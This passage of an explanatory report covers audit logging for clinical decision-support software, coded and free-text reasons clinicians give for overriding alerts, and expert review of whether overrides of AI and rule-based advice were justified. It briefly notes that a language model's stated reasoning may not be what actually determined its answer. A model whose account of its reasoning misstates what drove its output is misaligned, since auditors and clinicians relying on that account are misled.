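The message has no outcome for modified suggestions. If a doctor accepts a suggested prescription and then halves the dose, the vendor may receive only "accepted".

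The record software also sends nothing when the user ignores a card, partly because the user might still act on it later. Suppose a vendor's service returns 200 cards and receives 60 acceptances and 20 overrides. The vendor could truthfully report that clinicians accepted 75% of the cards they responded to, although they accepted only 30% of all the cards. The vendor cannot tell how many of the other 120 cards anyone saw, because the record software does not have to display every card and the message has no field for the display time. The message has no field for the user either, although the original request usually identifies them.

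CDS Hooks also allows "system actions", changes the software may make to the record without showing anyone. The hospital has to log these itself, since no user will respond to them.

A complete record needs both the vendor's log and the hospital's. The vendor usually has the inputs, the model version and the output, while the hospital has the display, the orders and the outcome. The card's identifier links the two logs only if both sides store it. If a card has no identifier, the record software sends no feedback.

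The current published version of CDS Hooks is 2.0.1. According to HL7's *Change Log*, version 2.0 added the feedback message, so a hospital whose software supports only version 1.0 lacks it. HL7's *Validation Results for CDSHooks* (2026) contains a request to publish version 3.0.0 but still lists 2.0.1 as current. Version 3.0.0 will not fix the problem of modifications, because its feedback message, defined in HL7's *CDSHooks Feedback*, still permits only "accepted" and "overridden".

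### AuditEvent and Provenance records

HL7 also maintains FHIR, a standard that divides health data into units such as a single laboratory result or prescription. Two of its record types are useful for an audit log. An AuditEvent records an event, such as a nurse opening the sepsis alert. A Provenance record describes how a piece of data was produced, for example that model 3.2 calculated a score of 0.71 from a particular lactate result.

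FHIR's current version is 5.0.0, and HL7 has put a draft of version 6 to a second full ballot. In that draft, HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* requires the type of event, at least one participant, the system that reported the event and the time that system recorded it. The time the event occurred is optional, so a hospital that wants to measure response times has to make that field compulsory itself.

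The word "outcome" also has a different meaning in each source. In an AuditEvent it means whether the event succeeded, for example whether the alert loaded. In CDS Hooks it means acceptance or override, and in MedLog it covers what happened afterwards. An analyst who merges the three without renaming the fields could count every alert that loaded properly as a success.

HL7 expects the record software and the server to log the same event separately, because a missing or conflicting entry can reveal a fault. The analyst has to match these duplic
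entries before counting alerts, to avoid counting the same alert twice.

HL7's *Resource Provenance* allows a record to refer to the exact version of a laboratory result, but not every system keeps old versions. If the hospital's system doesn't, a reference to the lactate of 4.1 will lead the reviewer to the corrected value of 1.4.

HL7's draft *AI Transparency on FHIR* would also require a label on every record that AI had produced or changed. The label indicates only that AI was involved. The model version, the prompt, the input data and the human reviewer go into a Provenance record, which the draft makes optional. A hospital could therefore comply with the draft and still be unable to find out which model produced a score.

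### Reproducing a language model's answer

A language model's answer depends on all the text that it received, so the log needs some additional fields:

- the full prompt, including any instructions from the developer that the clinician does not see
- the retrieved passages, with the version of each document
- the exact model snapshot, since a product name may cover several
- the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answer is
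- the answer itself, word for word.

The log must record the model's answer because running the same prompt again may produce a different answer. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. When the temperature setting is zero, the software always picks the most likely piece, which removes this source of variation.

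Rounding can still change the output. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In a common number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it starts with the last two. A busy server may order its calculations differently from an idle one. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. The vendor may also have withdrawn the snapshot, which makes an exact rerun impossible.

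Reruns can still show whether a fault is common. A wrong dose that appears in 30 of 50 reruns is a recurring problem. If it never appears, the fault may still be there but rare, since an error with a 2% chance of occurring in each run would be absent from all 50 more than a third of the time.

If a system takes the majority answer from three runs, as the San Diego one does, its log should contain all three answers. Otherwise a reviewer cannot tell a unanimous result from a two-to-one vote.

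### Detecting changes to the log

After a patient comes to harm, somebody may have a motive to alter the log. Alu and Oluwadare propose a way to detect this as part of their framework for AI advice with verified sources:

1. The software writes an entry with the time, user, session, question, patient data, retrieved documents, reasoning steps and an identifier for the answer.
2. It calculates a hash of the entry, which is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single character in the entry produces a completely different hash.
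3. The clinical data stay in the hospital's own storage. Only the hash goes to a permissioned ledger, which is a shared database that approved institutions maintain together.
4. An auditor later recalculates the hash from the stored entry and compares it with the one on the ledger.

If somebody has replaced the retrieved guideline with another, the two hashes will differ. But matching hashes prove only that the entry has not changed since the software calculated the first hash. If the software recorded the wrong time, the hashes will still match, and if it never wrote an entry, there will be no hashes to compare.

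The hospital needs other records to check whether the log is true and complete. It could compare the logged lactate with the laboratory's files. It could also count the scores: a patient monitored for 24 hours by a model that runs every hour should have 24, so a log with 21 is missing three. The reasoning steps are harder to verify because a language model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer, and hashing them doesn't show whether they were.

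Alu and Oluwadare also store the patient data in each entry as hashes, to protect privacy. A reviewer can't read a lactate value from its hash, so the hospital must keep the original value somewhere else. The protection is weak for short values. There are only 300 possible lactate results between 0.1 and 30.0 with one decimal place, so anybody who knows the hashing formula can try them all. Adding a secret random string to each value before hashing it would prevent this.

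The example entry in the paper has no fields for the model version, the clinician's response or the patient's outcome. In the paper's sepsis scenario, the log records the question, the guideline passage and a hash of the reasoning, but not what the clinician did. The log could help explain where a recommendation came from, but it could not be used to count overrides. The framework would also log every update to its medical library, so an auditor could find out which version of a guideline was in force on the day.

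Alu and Oluwadare have designed this system but not built it. They expect the ledger to respond in under a second but have not measured this. They plan to test the system in simulations and then with 50 to 60 clinicians, measuring citation accuracy, the time logging adds, and clinicians' workload and trust. None of the planned tests has an auditor reconstruct a past case or find an altered entry, which would be the obvious way to test an audit log.

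MedLog has more practical evidence behind it. Noori and colleagues applied it in four deployments in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam. In one of them, the records showed that a model that predicted whether patients would attend appointments performed worse during severe weather.

A single hospital may not need a shared ledger to detect tampering. It could hash its whole log every night and deposit the hash with an outside body. A ledger makes more sense when several institutions have to rely on each other's records.

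### Storage, privacy and access

Logs for numerical models need little storage. A hospital that scores 500 patients every hour produces about 4.4 million log entries a year, which take up 22 gigabytes at 5 kilobytes each. Images and long prompts need far more space.

MedLog limits its storage needs by sampling and by setting how long to keep each kind of entry, though the law also sets some retention periods. It also uses write-behind caching, which holds new entries in temporary memory and saves them to permanent storage later. This keeps logging from slowing the system, but a crash could destroy unsaved entries, including those from just before the failure.

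Privacy is a reason to limit what the log holds and who can read it. The log duplicates part of the patient's record and adds a detailed account of how staff behaved. HL7 describes AuditEvents as very sensitive and says access should be tightly controlled. Patients may see entries about the use of their own data, but the hospital may have to mask parts of those entries.

How much of the log a person should see depends on their task. Somebody investigating a death may need the full entry, including the nurse's name. A vendor checking whether its model has become less accurate needs the inputs, scores and outcomes, but not the names. If managers routinely see how each nurse responded, nurses may start choosing the button that looks best, which would make the log less accurate. The software should also record each time somebody reads the log.

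The hospital can replace each patient's name in the log with a code and store the key separately, under stricter access rules. Removing all identifiers would also protect patients, but the hospital could no longer link log entries to later outcomes.

A ledger is designed to prevent anyone from removing entries, so patient data stored on it would remain after the hospital no longer had a reason to keep them. If the ledger holds only hashes, the hospital can delete the original entry and the secret string that went into its hash. The hash stays on the ledger, but nobody can practically use it to recover the patient's data.

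## Recording why clinicians override

In the invented log entry for a sepsis alert, the nurse gave "Values due to recent surgery" as the reason for dismissing it. A reviewer can check most of the other fields against hospital records, but the reason is the nurse's own account, and the nurse may have entered it only to close the window. Some systems offer a list of coded reasons, some a free-text box, and some both.

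### What a stated reason is for

Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found little published work on why hospitals collect reasons at all. They describe four common purposes:

- to document that the clinician knew about the risk, in case the patient comes to harm or sues
- to inform the next person who handles the order, such as a pharmacist
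- to make the clinician pause, by asking them to justify the decision
- to show the people who maintain the alerts which ones need fixing.

A reason chosen with one click can't serve everyone who reads the override record. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens the effect of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. "Benefit outweighs risk" is useful to have on file if the patient sues. The pharmacist wants to know whether the doctor has lowered the warfarin dose, and the maintenance team needs to know whether the alert failed to account for a recent clotting test. A doctor who thinks the alert is always wrong would help the maintenance team by writing that, but may not want a lawyer to read it.

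Pharmacists often get little from the override reasons clinicians record. Wright and colleagues note that the reasons rarely reach pharmacies outside the hospital. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) report in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts* that pharmacists who do see the reasons often find them ambiguous.

### Drug-interaction alerts at ten American sites

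Wright and colleagues collected data on every drug-interaction alert that ten American health organisations showed in 2016. Clinicians overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts and gave a coded reason for 71% of the overrides. Each site offered between 3 and 100 reasons, and the researchers sorted the total of 177 into 12 categories.

| Category | Share of stated reasons | Distinct reasons | Sites offering one |
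|---|---|---|---|
| Will monitor or take precautions | 39.6% | 7 | 5 |
| Not clinically significant | 20.5% | 22 | 9 |
| Benefit outweighs risk | 18.2% | 14 | 9 |
| Patient tolerated it before | 5.9% | 5 | 5 |
| Dose adjusted | 5.1% | 4 | 3 |
| Unrelated to drug interactions | 4.2% | 89 | 7 |
| Not the recipient's responsibility | 2.6% | 9 | 4 |
| Not ordering a medication | 2.6% | 6 | 2 |
| Agrees, but overrode the alert | 0.6% | 4 | 3 |
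| See comments | 0.4% | 4 | 3 |
| Order is urgent | 0.3% | 11 | 4 |
| Error in data | 0.1% | 2 | 2 |

Half of the 177 reasons, including "Patient is NOT pregnant" and "Barrett's esophagus", had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many sites used one list for every kind of medication alert, in some cases because their software allowed nothing else. Clinicians picked an irrelevant reason almost 85,000 times, so at least some of them were not choosing carefully. A shared list also fits poorly because valid reasons differ by type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review, found that clinicians often override allergy alerts because the risk of a cross-reaction is low, a reason that makes no sense for an interaction between two drugs.

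The percentages represent American practice less well than a sample of two million reasons suggests. One site, which offered 16 options, supplied two thirds of the reasons because it had by far the most alerts and required clinicians to give a reason. Only half the sites offered "will monitor", so clinicians at the other sites who planned to monitor the patient had to choose another option or leave the field blank.

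Many of the reasons clinicians select are promises to act later. Choosing "will monitor" almost never ordered a test, so the clinician still had to remember to order one. Choosing "defer to pharmacist" did not necessarily notify a pharmacist. Some systems did not let clinicians stop the patient's existing drug from within the alert, so a doctor who agreed with the warning had to override it, state that they would stop the other drug, and then stop it separately. An analyst who counts overrides would record that doctor as disagreeing with the warning.

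Most of the study's eight recommendations therefore concern the alert. Hospitals should interrupt clinicians only for severe interactions, and the alert should display recent test results and take them into account. It should also let clinicians order monitoring, cancel the new drug or stop the old one. The list of reasons should be short and specific to the two drugs. The software should store the clinician's reasoning where other staff and the alert's developers can see it, and pass it on to the nurse or pharmacist. If a clinician defers to somebody else, that person should have to approve the order. Clinicians also need a way to complain directly to the maintenance team, which should reply promptly. Wright and colleagues accept that all this is expensive and suggest starting with the most frequent and most dangerous interactions. They did not measure whether any of the reasons were useful.

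### Comments that exposed faulty rules

Wright and colleagues left out free-text reasons, partly because clinicians sometimes type confidential information, even passwords, into them. But free text can be the best evidence that an alert is faulty. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reviewing overrides noticed that some comments were angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) turned this observation into a systematic search in *Cranky comments*.

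Aaron and colleagues sampled up to 50 comments for each of the 120 alert rules that had at least 10, for a total of 4,868 comments. One reviewer compared the comments with the patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second checked the first reviewer's conclusions. They judged 62 rules to be broken and another 13 to need improvement. These 75 rules made up 62.5% of those examined and 26.6% of the 282 that had fired during the study. The researchers do not report what share of the comments pointed to a fault.

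The team classed a rule as broken if even one alert contradicted its stated logic, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. But the team did not examine rules with few comments, and some of those may have been faulty too.

One broken rule was meant to warn doctors when a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. A doctor commented, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3". The laboratory sometimes stored a word such as "hemolyzed", which describes a damaged blood sample, in place of a number, and the word set off the alert. After the repair, the rule's alerts fell from 977 a week to 474. Another rule recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol in a different class. A third prompted doctors to check blood levels of cyclosporine in patients who used the drug only as eye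 drops.

The team would have learnt from the coded reason "inaccurate warning" that doctors disagreed with the potassium alert, but not where to look for the fault.

The team also tested three ways of deciding which rules to investigate first. When they ranked rules by how often clinicians commented, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance. When they used a list of words and punctuation that suggest annoyance, 16 of the top 20 were faulty, and with a classifier trained on labelled comments, 17 were. The hospital group did not need the classifier, because the comments averaged 25 characters and there were about 55 a day. The maintenance team could read them all in a daily email with the cranky ones highlighted.

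Override comments can reveal a rule that has been wrong since it went live. A hospital that watches only for sudden changes in alert volume would miss such a rule. Comments, like override logs in general, can't reveal a rule that fails to fire.

Feedback can work quickly when an alert is bad enough. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes an alert that fired 1,866 times in five days. Clinicians dismissed 91% of these alerts and reported that something seemed wrong, and the hospital removed the alert within ten days of launch.

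An alert can also fire as designed but at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that asked doctors to verify a new patient's home medications. It fired if they started before the pharmacists had finished their part. A doctor who overrides it may agree with the advice and object only to the timing, so a useful list of reasons has to separate bad timing from disagreement with the advice.

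### The AHRQ taxonomy

Hospitals that write their own lists of override reasons can't easily compare results. *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2024), produced for AHRQ, sorts reasons from 30 articles and six organisations into six domains. PC CDS stands for patient-centered clinical decision support, which may advise patients as well as clinicians. The researchers meant the categories for analysis, and most are too long and abstract to display on a button. A follow-up, *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Boxwala, Correa and colleagues, 2025), suggests wording that software could display.

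| Domain | Example of suggested wording |
|---|---|
| The advice does not apply to the patient | "Already performed" |
| It came at the wrong time or to the wrong person | "Not my role" |
| The recipient doubts the evidence | "Outdated evidence" |
| The recipient is concerned about health outcomes | "Benefits outweigh risks" |
| It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | "Patient prefers alternative" |
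| It is not convenient or feasible | "Too expensive for patient" |

The 2025 version has 28 subcategories. It added one for patients who prefer an alternative treatment and moved contraindications (conditions that make a treatment unsafe for a patient) from the first domain to the fourth. An analyst comparing domain totals between the two versions has to allow for that move.

Some of the suggested reasons have a blank for the developer to fill in, as in "Contraindication: gastrointestinal bleeding". The 2025 report proposes a standard code for each subcategory, with the wording attached as text. It acknowledges that analysts would then receive the code for "contraindication" but not the mention of bleeding. The CDS Hooks standard would also have to change to hold the code and the text together.

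The taxonomy classifies the reasons people give for overriding, and Boxwala and colleagues exclude the underlying fault from its scope. If a doctor clicks "Contraindication", somebody still has to find out whether the software ignored the patient's condition or the record omitted it. The evidence for the taxonomy is also thin. The researchers tested it through a few interviews and sorting exercises, and no hospital had piloted it by June 2025.

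### Sorting overrides by the source of the disagreement

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose five categories, which they designed for deciding which part of an AI system to retrain:

- **Missing context:** the clinician knows something about the patient that the system does not.
- **Clinical judgement:** the clinician has the same information but reaches a different conclusion.
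- **Workflow:** the clinician agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools.
- **Protocol:** an institutional rule takes precedence.
- **Capability:** the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice.

Software would infer these categories rather than have clinicians choose them from a list. It would use what the clinician did instead of following the advice, the clinician's earlier overrides, how colleagues responded to the same advice, and any stated reason, which Singh and colleagues call "a direct if noisy label". It would then give a probability for each category.

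The two schemes mostly agree on overrides caused by lack of time or by institutional policy. They differ on these three:

| Override | AHRQ taxonomy | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse dismisses a sepsis alert because recent surgery explains the values | Does not apply to the patient | Missing context if the model had no data on the surgery, clinical judgement if it did |
| A doctor does not start a recommended heart drug because the patient can't afford it | Not feasible: cost | Missing context, if the system had no information about cost |
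| A nurse practitioner who has never started that drug refers the patient and clicks "Cardiologist responsibility" | Wrong recipient | Capability |

In the sepsis case, nobody can apply the five-category scheme without a log of the model's inputs. In the second case, the AHRQ code is more useful because a hospital can address cost, whereas "missing context" could equally mean that the patient had stopped taking their tablets.

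The nurse practitioner's case is the best argument for inferring the category. The AHRQ list includes "Don't know how", but a professional may be reluctant to put that in a permanent record. However, the inference could be unfair, because a clinician who often rejects advice that experienced colleagues accept may be right rather than unskilled. Singh and colleagues developed the scheme from work on a single platform and have not yet reported a test of it.

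### Why stated reasons mislead

Clinicians in a hurry may pick whatever closes the alert fastest. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason. Another 43.3% were recorded only as "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the physician overrode the alert. Nonsense such as "CCCC" made up 68% of the free-text entries. The Boston comments were far more informative, so a hospital should read a sample of its own comments before relying on them.

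Sometimes none of the override options matches the clinician's reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Apart from "other", every override option was a promise, such as "will review chart", and these promises accounted for 89% of the 742 overrides. Clinicians wrote in the comment box that the patient could not tolerate the drug, that they disagreed with the advice or that another doctor was responsible, none of which was an option on the list.

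Including "other" in a list of override reasons helps only if clinicians explain what they mean by it. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in American primary care, prescribers chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation only 18 times.

The most common reason in that study, at 43.9%, was "will monitor as recommended". Some prescribers may have chosen it defensively, since it would look responsible if the patient came to harm. None of these studies measured how often that happens, but a hospital could check by counting how many of the promised tests were then ordered.

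### Better reasons and their cost in clicks

A short list of reasons written for each alert adds no clicks, but the hospital has to maintain more lists. Clinicians may still not give a reason. Two of the ten American sites offered only three reasons each, and clinicians gave a reason for 8% of overrides at one site and 82% at the other.

If giving a reason is compulsory, clinicians will always enter one, but it may not be honest. The site with the 8% rate had 273,203 overrides in 2016, so a compulsory reason would have required about 251,000 extra clicks. At two seconds each, that is about 140 hours of clinicians' time a year.

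Options that carry out an action can save clicks. If "will monitor" also orders the test, the clinician does not have to place a separate order, and the log shows that the test was ordered. A clinician who defers can be required to name the responsible person. This adds clicks for both people, but it prevents each from assuming that the other is dealing with the problem.

Singh and colleagues recommend one or two clicks per response and regard even ten seconds as too long for clinicians who handle dozens of recommendations an hour. At 30 recommendations an hour, ten seconds each would add up to five minutes. A hospital that wants more detail could ask for a written explanation after a random 5% of overrides. It could also shuffle the options for a week to see whether clinicians keep choosing whichever comes first.

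Some experts whom Boxwala and colleagues interviewed for the 2025 report suspected that clinicians choose override reasons more carefully when they believe somebody will read and act on them. The report suggests telling clinicians how the hospital uses their reasons, and possibly not asking for a reason when it would have little value.

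## Judging whether an override was right

If a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert and gives "recent surgery" as the reason, neither the click nor the reason shows whether the decision was right. To find out, hospitals and researchers ask clinicians who weren't involved in the case to read the patient's record and judge the decision. Their judgment becomes the reference standard for the override, so its value depends on which cases they read, what information they have and how much they agree with one another.

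### Rating the advice and the response separately

Judging whether an override was appropriate means asking both whether the advice was right for the patient and whether the clinician had good grounds for overriding it at the time. For example, software might recommend halving a drug's dose because of last month's kidney test, when a test from this morning shows that the kidneys have recovered. The advice is wrong, and a doctor who rejects it after reading the new result has made a sound decision. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread would also reject it, but would be right only by luck. Reviewers who gave each override a single rating would count both as appropriate.

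A sound decision can also turn out badly. A nurse may override a sepsis alert with good reason to think that surgery explains the patient's blood results, and cultures may show two days later that the patient had sepsis. The override was wrong because the alert was correct, but the nurse was not careless. The people who maintain the alert need the rating of its advice, and whoever trains the nurses needs the rating of the nurse's response.

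Potential harm needs its own rating. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, scored AI systems' decisions about hospital patients from 0 to 2 for clinical validity and from 0 to 3 for potential harm. An unjustified blood test scores low for validity but may do no real harm, and a defensible treatment can still carry a moderate risk. A hospital that counts inappropriate overrides without rating harm gives an ignored warning about a duplicate vitamin the same weight as one about a tenfold overdose.

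Reviewers also have to know what the clinician did instead. A doctor who rejects a recommended antibiotic may have prescribed a better one or none at all.

### Choosing which cases to review

Few hospitals can review every override. If two reviewers each spent ten minutes on every case, 600 overrides would take them 200 hours in total. A simple random sample represents the whole but contains few overrides of the rarer alerts, which may be the most dangerous. Reviewers can instead sample a fixed number of overrides for each alert type, but then they have to weight the results by how common each type is.

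Suppose clinicians at a hospital overrode 9,000 allergy alerts and 1,000 alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, and that 90% of the allergy overrides and 12% of the dose overrides were appropriate. A reviewer who samples 100 of each and pools the results will report that 51% of overrides were appropriate, when the true share is 82%.

Small groups also give imprecise results. If 318 of 600 overrides are appropriate, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way. If 6 of 50 are appropriate, the true share could plausibly be from 5% to 24%.

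The sample should include advice that clinicians followed, because a review of overrides alone cannot find advice that clinicians were wrong to accept. The choice of which outputs to review also matters. The chart review of the Nairobi clinics by Agweyu and colleagues covered only visits in which the clinician had asked AI Consult for its most comprehensive kind of answer, rather than a short summary or only a management plan. Some clinicians asked more than once, so the 1,469 visits produced 1,880 answers, but the reviewers judged only the first answer in each visit. A clinician who asked again after a poor first answer may have acted on the second.

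### What the reviewers see

To judge a response fairly, a reviewer needs the information the clinician had at that moment, including the original versions of any values the laboratory later corrected. Later information should stay hidden at first. People who know how a case ended tend to think they would have predicted the outcome, so the same override looks worse if the patient died.

Chen and colleagues accepted some risk of hindsight bias. They told raters each patient's final diagnosis because it reveals dangers that clinicians missed at the time. They withheld later test results and the name of the AI system. A language model scored every decision, and clinicians rated a sample to check its scores. To limit hindsight bias, the model's instructions told it, for example, to accept any defensible alternative and not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis before the evidence supported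 it. Such rules help, but human reviewers who know the diagnosis cannot choose to forget it.

Reviewers can also suffer from automation bias. A physician who reads the software's advice before forming an opinion may adopt it, and will then judge an override of that advice to be wrong. A hospital could deal with both problems by revealing the case in stages:

1. The reviewer reads the chart as it stood when the alert appeared and writes down what they would do.
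2. The reviewer sees the advice and rates it.
3. The reviewer sees the clinician's response and stated reason, but not the clinician's name, and rates the response.
4. The reviewer sees the outcome and may revise the rating of the advice, but not the rating of the response.

The stated reason for the override comes late in the review because a reviewer who has read "recent surgery" may stop looking for other explanations. The reviewer still needs it, because the nurse may have learnt something at the bedside that nobody entered in the chart.

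Language models could review far more cases than physicians can, but Chen and colleagues found that their model and the clinicians disagreed most about potential harm. Hospitals therefore have most reason to doubt a model's harm ratings, which they would rely on if they used it to pick out dangerous overrides.

### Agreement between reviewers

If two physicians review the same override and disagree, at least one of their verdicts is a poor reference standard. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

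$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of cases in which the reviewers agree, and *p_e* is the share in which they would be expected to agree if each gave every verdict as often as before but assigned them to cases at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two reviewers each call 90 of 100 overrides appropriate and give the same verdict in 84 cases. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is 0.11 (0.02 ÷ 0.18). If each had called 50 appropriate, the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68. A report of 84% agreement therefore means little unless it also gives how often the reviewers gave each verdict.

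Agweyu and colleagues tried to make their reviewers consistent. They chose 30 physicians from 162 applicants, trained them for half a day and tested them on 30 records that four of the study's authors had already rated. The test was lenient, since a physician could pass despite being one step away from the agreed answer on up to half of the questions. All 30 passed. A second physician then rated a random 10% of the records without seeing the first physician's scores, so most records had only one reviewer.

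When each record has only one reviewer, that person's standards can affect the totals. One physician recorded 10 of the 37 major safety concerns about AI Consult's advice, although no physician reviewed more than 120 of the 1,469 records. That physician may have had an unusually bad batch or been stricter than the others. Chen and colleagues had three people rate every decision in their clinical sample, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. For the same effort, this approach gives more reliable judgments on fewer cases.

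### Overridden medication alerts

Researchers reviewed overrides of medication alerts long before language models gave clinical advice. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them, or about 83,000. The researchers reviewed 600 of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate. For kidney-dose alerts, they judged 12% of overrides appropriate.

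The 53% is a share of overrides, not of all alerts. If the 600 reflected the usual mix, prescribers inappropriately overrode about a quarter of the alerts they received. The figure also excludes the alerts they accepted, some of which may have been wrong.

The kidney-dose figure matters more for safety than the average. A hospital that knew only that about half of its overrides were appropriate might reasonably switch off many alerts to spare its staff. It would then lose the kidney-dose warnings too, even though prescribers were usually wrong to override them. An inappropriate override does not necessarily harm the patient, since many patients tolerate a dose that is somewhat too high.

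In a later study of hospital inpatients, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018) found that clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts. Hospital doctors may have received more irrelevant alerts than outpatient prescribers, so this rate does not show that their judgement was worse. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) cites override rates of more than 50% to 73% in its discussion of alert fatigue, in which clinicians become less responsive as alerts multiply. Fatigue is a plausible cause of many overrides, but the outpatient review suggests that a large share were reasonable responses to poor alerts.

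### Harmful advice in the final record

Chen and colleagues mention a real-world deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical documentation. The figure comes from the Nairobi chart review, in which clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of the harmful recommendations fully and 42 in part.

In the 67 cases where a recommendation reached the final documentation, the patient did not necessarily receive harmful treatment, and a recommendation adopted in part may have lost its dangerous element. The reviewers rated 78 of the 115 recommendations as minor concerns. The most common problem was an inappropriate medication, in 54 cases, followed by omission of an important possible diagnosis, in 37.

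The figure also does not show that the software put the harmful content in the notes. The reviewers attributed a change in the notes to AI Consult only if it matched something specific in the answer and departed from what the clinician had written before. That rule is sensible, but it could still attribute to the software a treatment the clinician had already decided on and not yet typed. Some of the harmful advice also only endorsed what was already in the notes.

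The reviewers also found 13 visits in which clinicians introduced a new risk unrelated to the model's answer. They would have missed these if they had looked only for harm from the software.

### Red alerts in a randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a second version of AI Consult, run in the same clinics in 2025. The trial involved 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly gave 52 of them the new version and left it switched off for the other 51. Clinicians no longer had to press a button, because the software read their notes as they wrote them and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

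Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the signal was red:

| Question | Answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely | 494 |
| | Mostly | 424 |
| | Neutral | 40 |
| | Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| | Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |
| Did the clinician follow it? | Fully | 195 |
| | Partly | 573 |
| | Not at all | 232 |
| Was the clinician's decision justified? | Yes | 284 |
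| | No | 716 |

The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe, but considered only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions justified. The second figure is a share of all 1,000 decisions, including those in which clinicians did what the software recommended, so it is not the share of overrides that were right. The paper's flow diagram shows this. It runs from the quality of the advice, to whether the clinician followed it, to whether the decision to follow it or not was justified.

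Even if the panel rejected all 232 decisions to ignore the advice, the totals show that it also rejected at least 484 of the 768 decisions to follow it fully or partly. The most likely explanation is that the panel often disapproved when a clinician took only part of some good advice. The totals are consistent with the panel approving of all 195 clinicians who followed the advice fully and only 89 of the other 805. They are equally consistent with the panel considering all 232 overrides justified, or none of them, so the figure for overrides has to come from the override branch of the diagram.

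People can also reasonably disagree with the ratings, because advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary. If the software recommends an extra blood test that the patient would have to pay for, a clinician might sensibly prescribe the treatment and skip the test. A panel that compares each decision with ideal care could rate that override as unjustified.

More than half of the responses were modifications, for which CDS Hooks has no outcome. The trial also could not show how often the red alerts changed a decision, because the software was off for the comparison group and produced no alerts to compare. Running it in silent mode for the 51 clinicians in that group would have shown how often they corrected the same problems unaided.

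### Better notes and similar outcomes

The trial's main question was whether patients did better. The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Two physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the clinician belonged to or what the software had advised, and a third decided if they disagreed. Reviewers of red alerts cannot be blinded to the software's advice, because it is part of what they are judging.

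Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this effect was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher).

The raw percentages slightly favour the group without AI, while the adjusted result favours the group with it. This may be because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, and another supplied 90 with AI and 585 without. If failure rates differed between clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects those differences.

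The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. None of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, appeared to result from the software. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

An earlier quality-improvement study in the same network had more favourable results. Agweyu and colleagues report that it covered about 40,000 visits with an almost identical tool and found more complete notes, closer adherence to clinical standards, and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. The trial's results are partly consistent with those findings. Among 2,000 visits that the panel reviewed for quality, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI, and diagnoses and notes also scored better.

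Several things could explain why ratings were better but outcomes were similar. About 98% of patients in either group avoided treatment failure, which left little to improve, and two weeks may be too short for better care to make a difference. The ratings may also overstate the change in care. The software let clinicians copy parts of its suggestions into their notes, so a panel reading those notes was sometimes grading text written by the model. Any review of overrides that relies on the chart has this problem. A copied treatment plan looks like accepted advice whether or not the patient received the treatment, and reviewers can only tell by checking prescriptions, test orders and follow-up.

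### How seldom studies report overrides

The Kenyan work is unusual in reporting how clinicians responded to the AI's advice. Naye and colleagues searched for studies that compared AI decision support in primary care with usual care or older software, and found 11. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI's advice, overrode it or relied on it. Only two had prespecified safety outcomes. The search ended in June 2025, before either Kenyan paper appeared.

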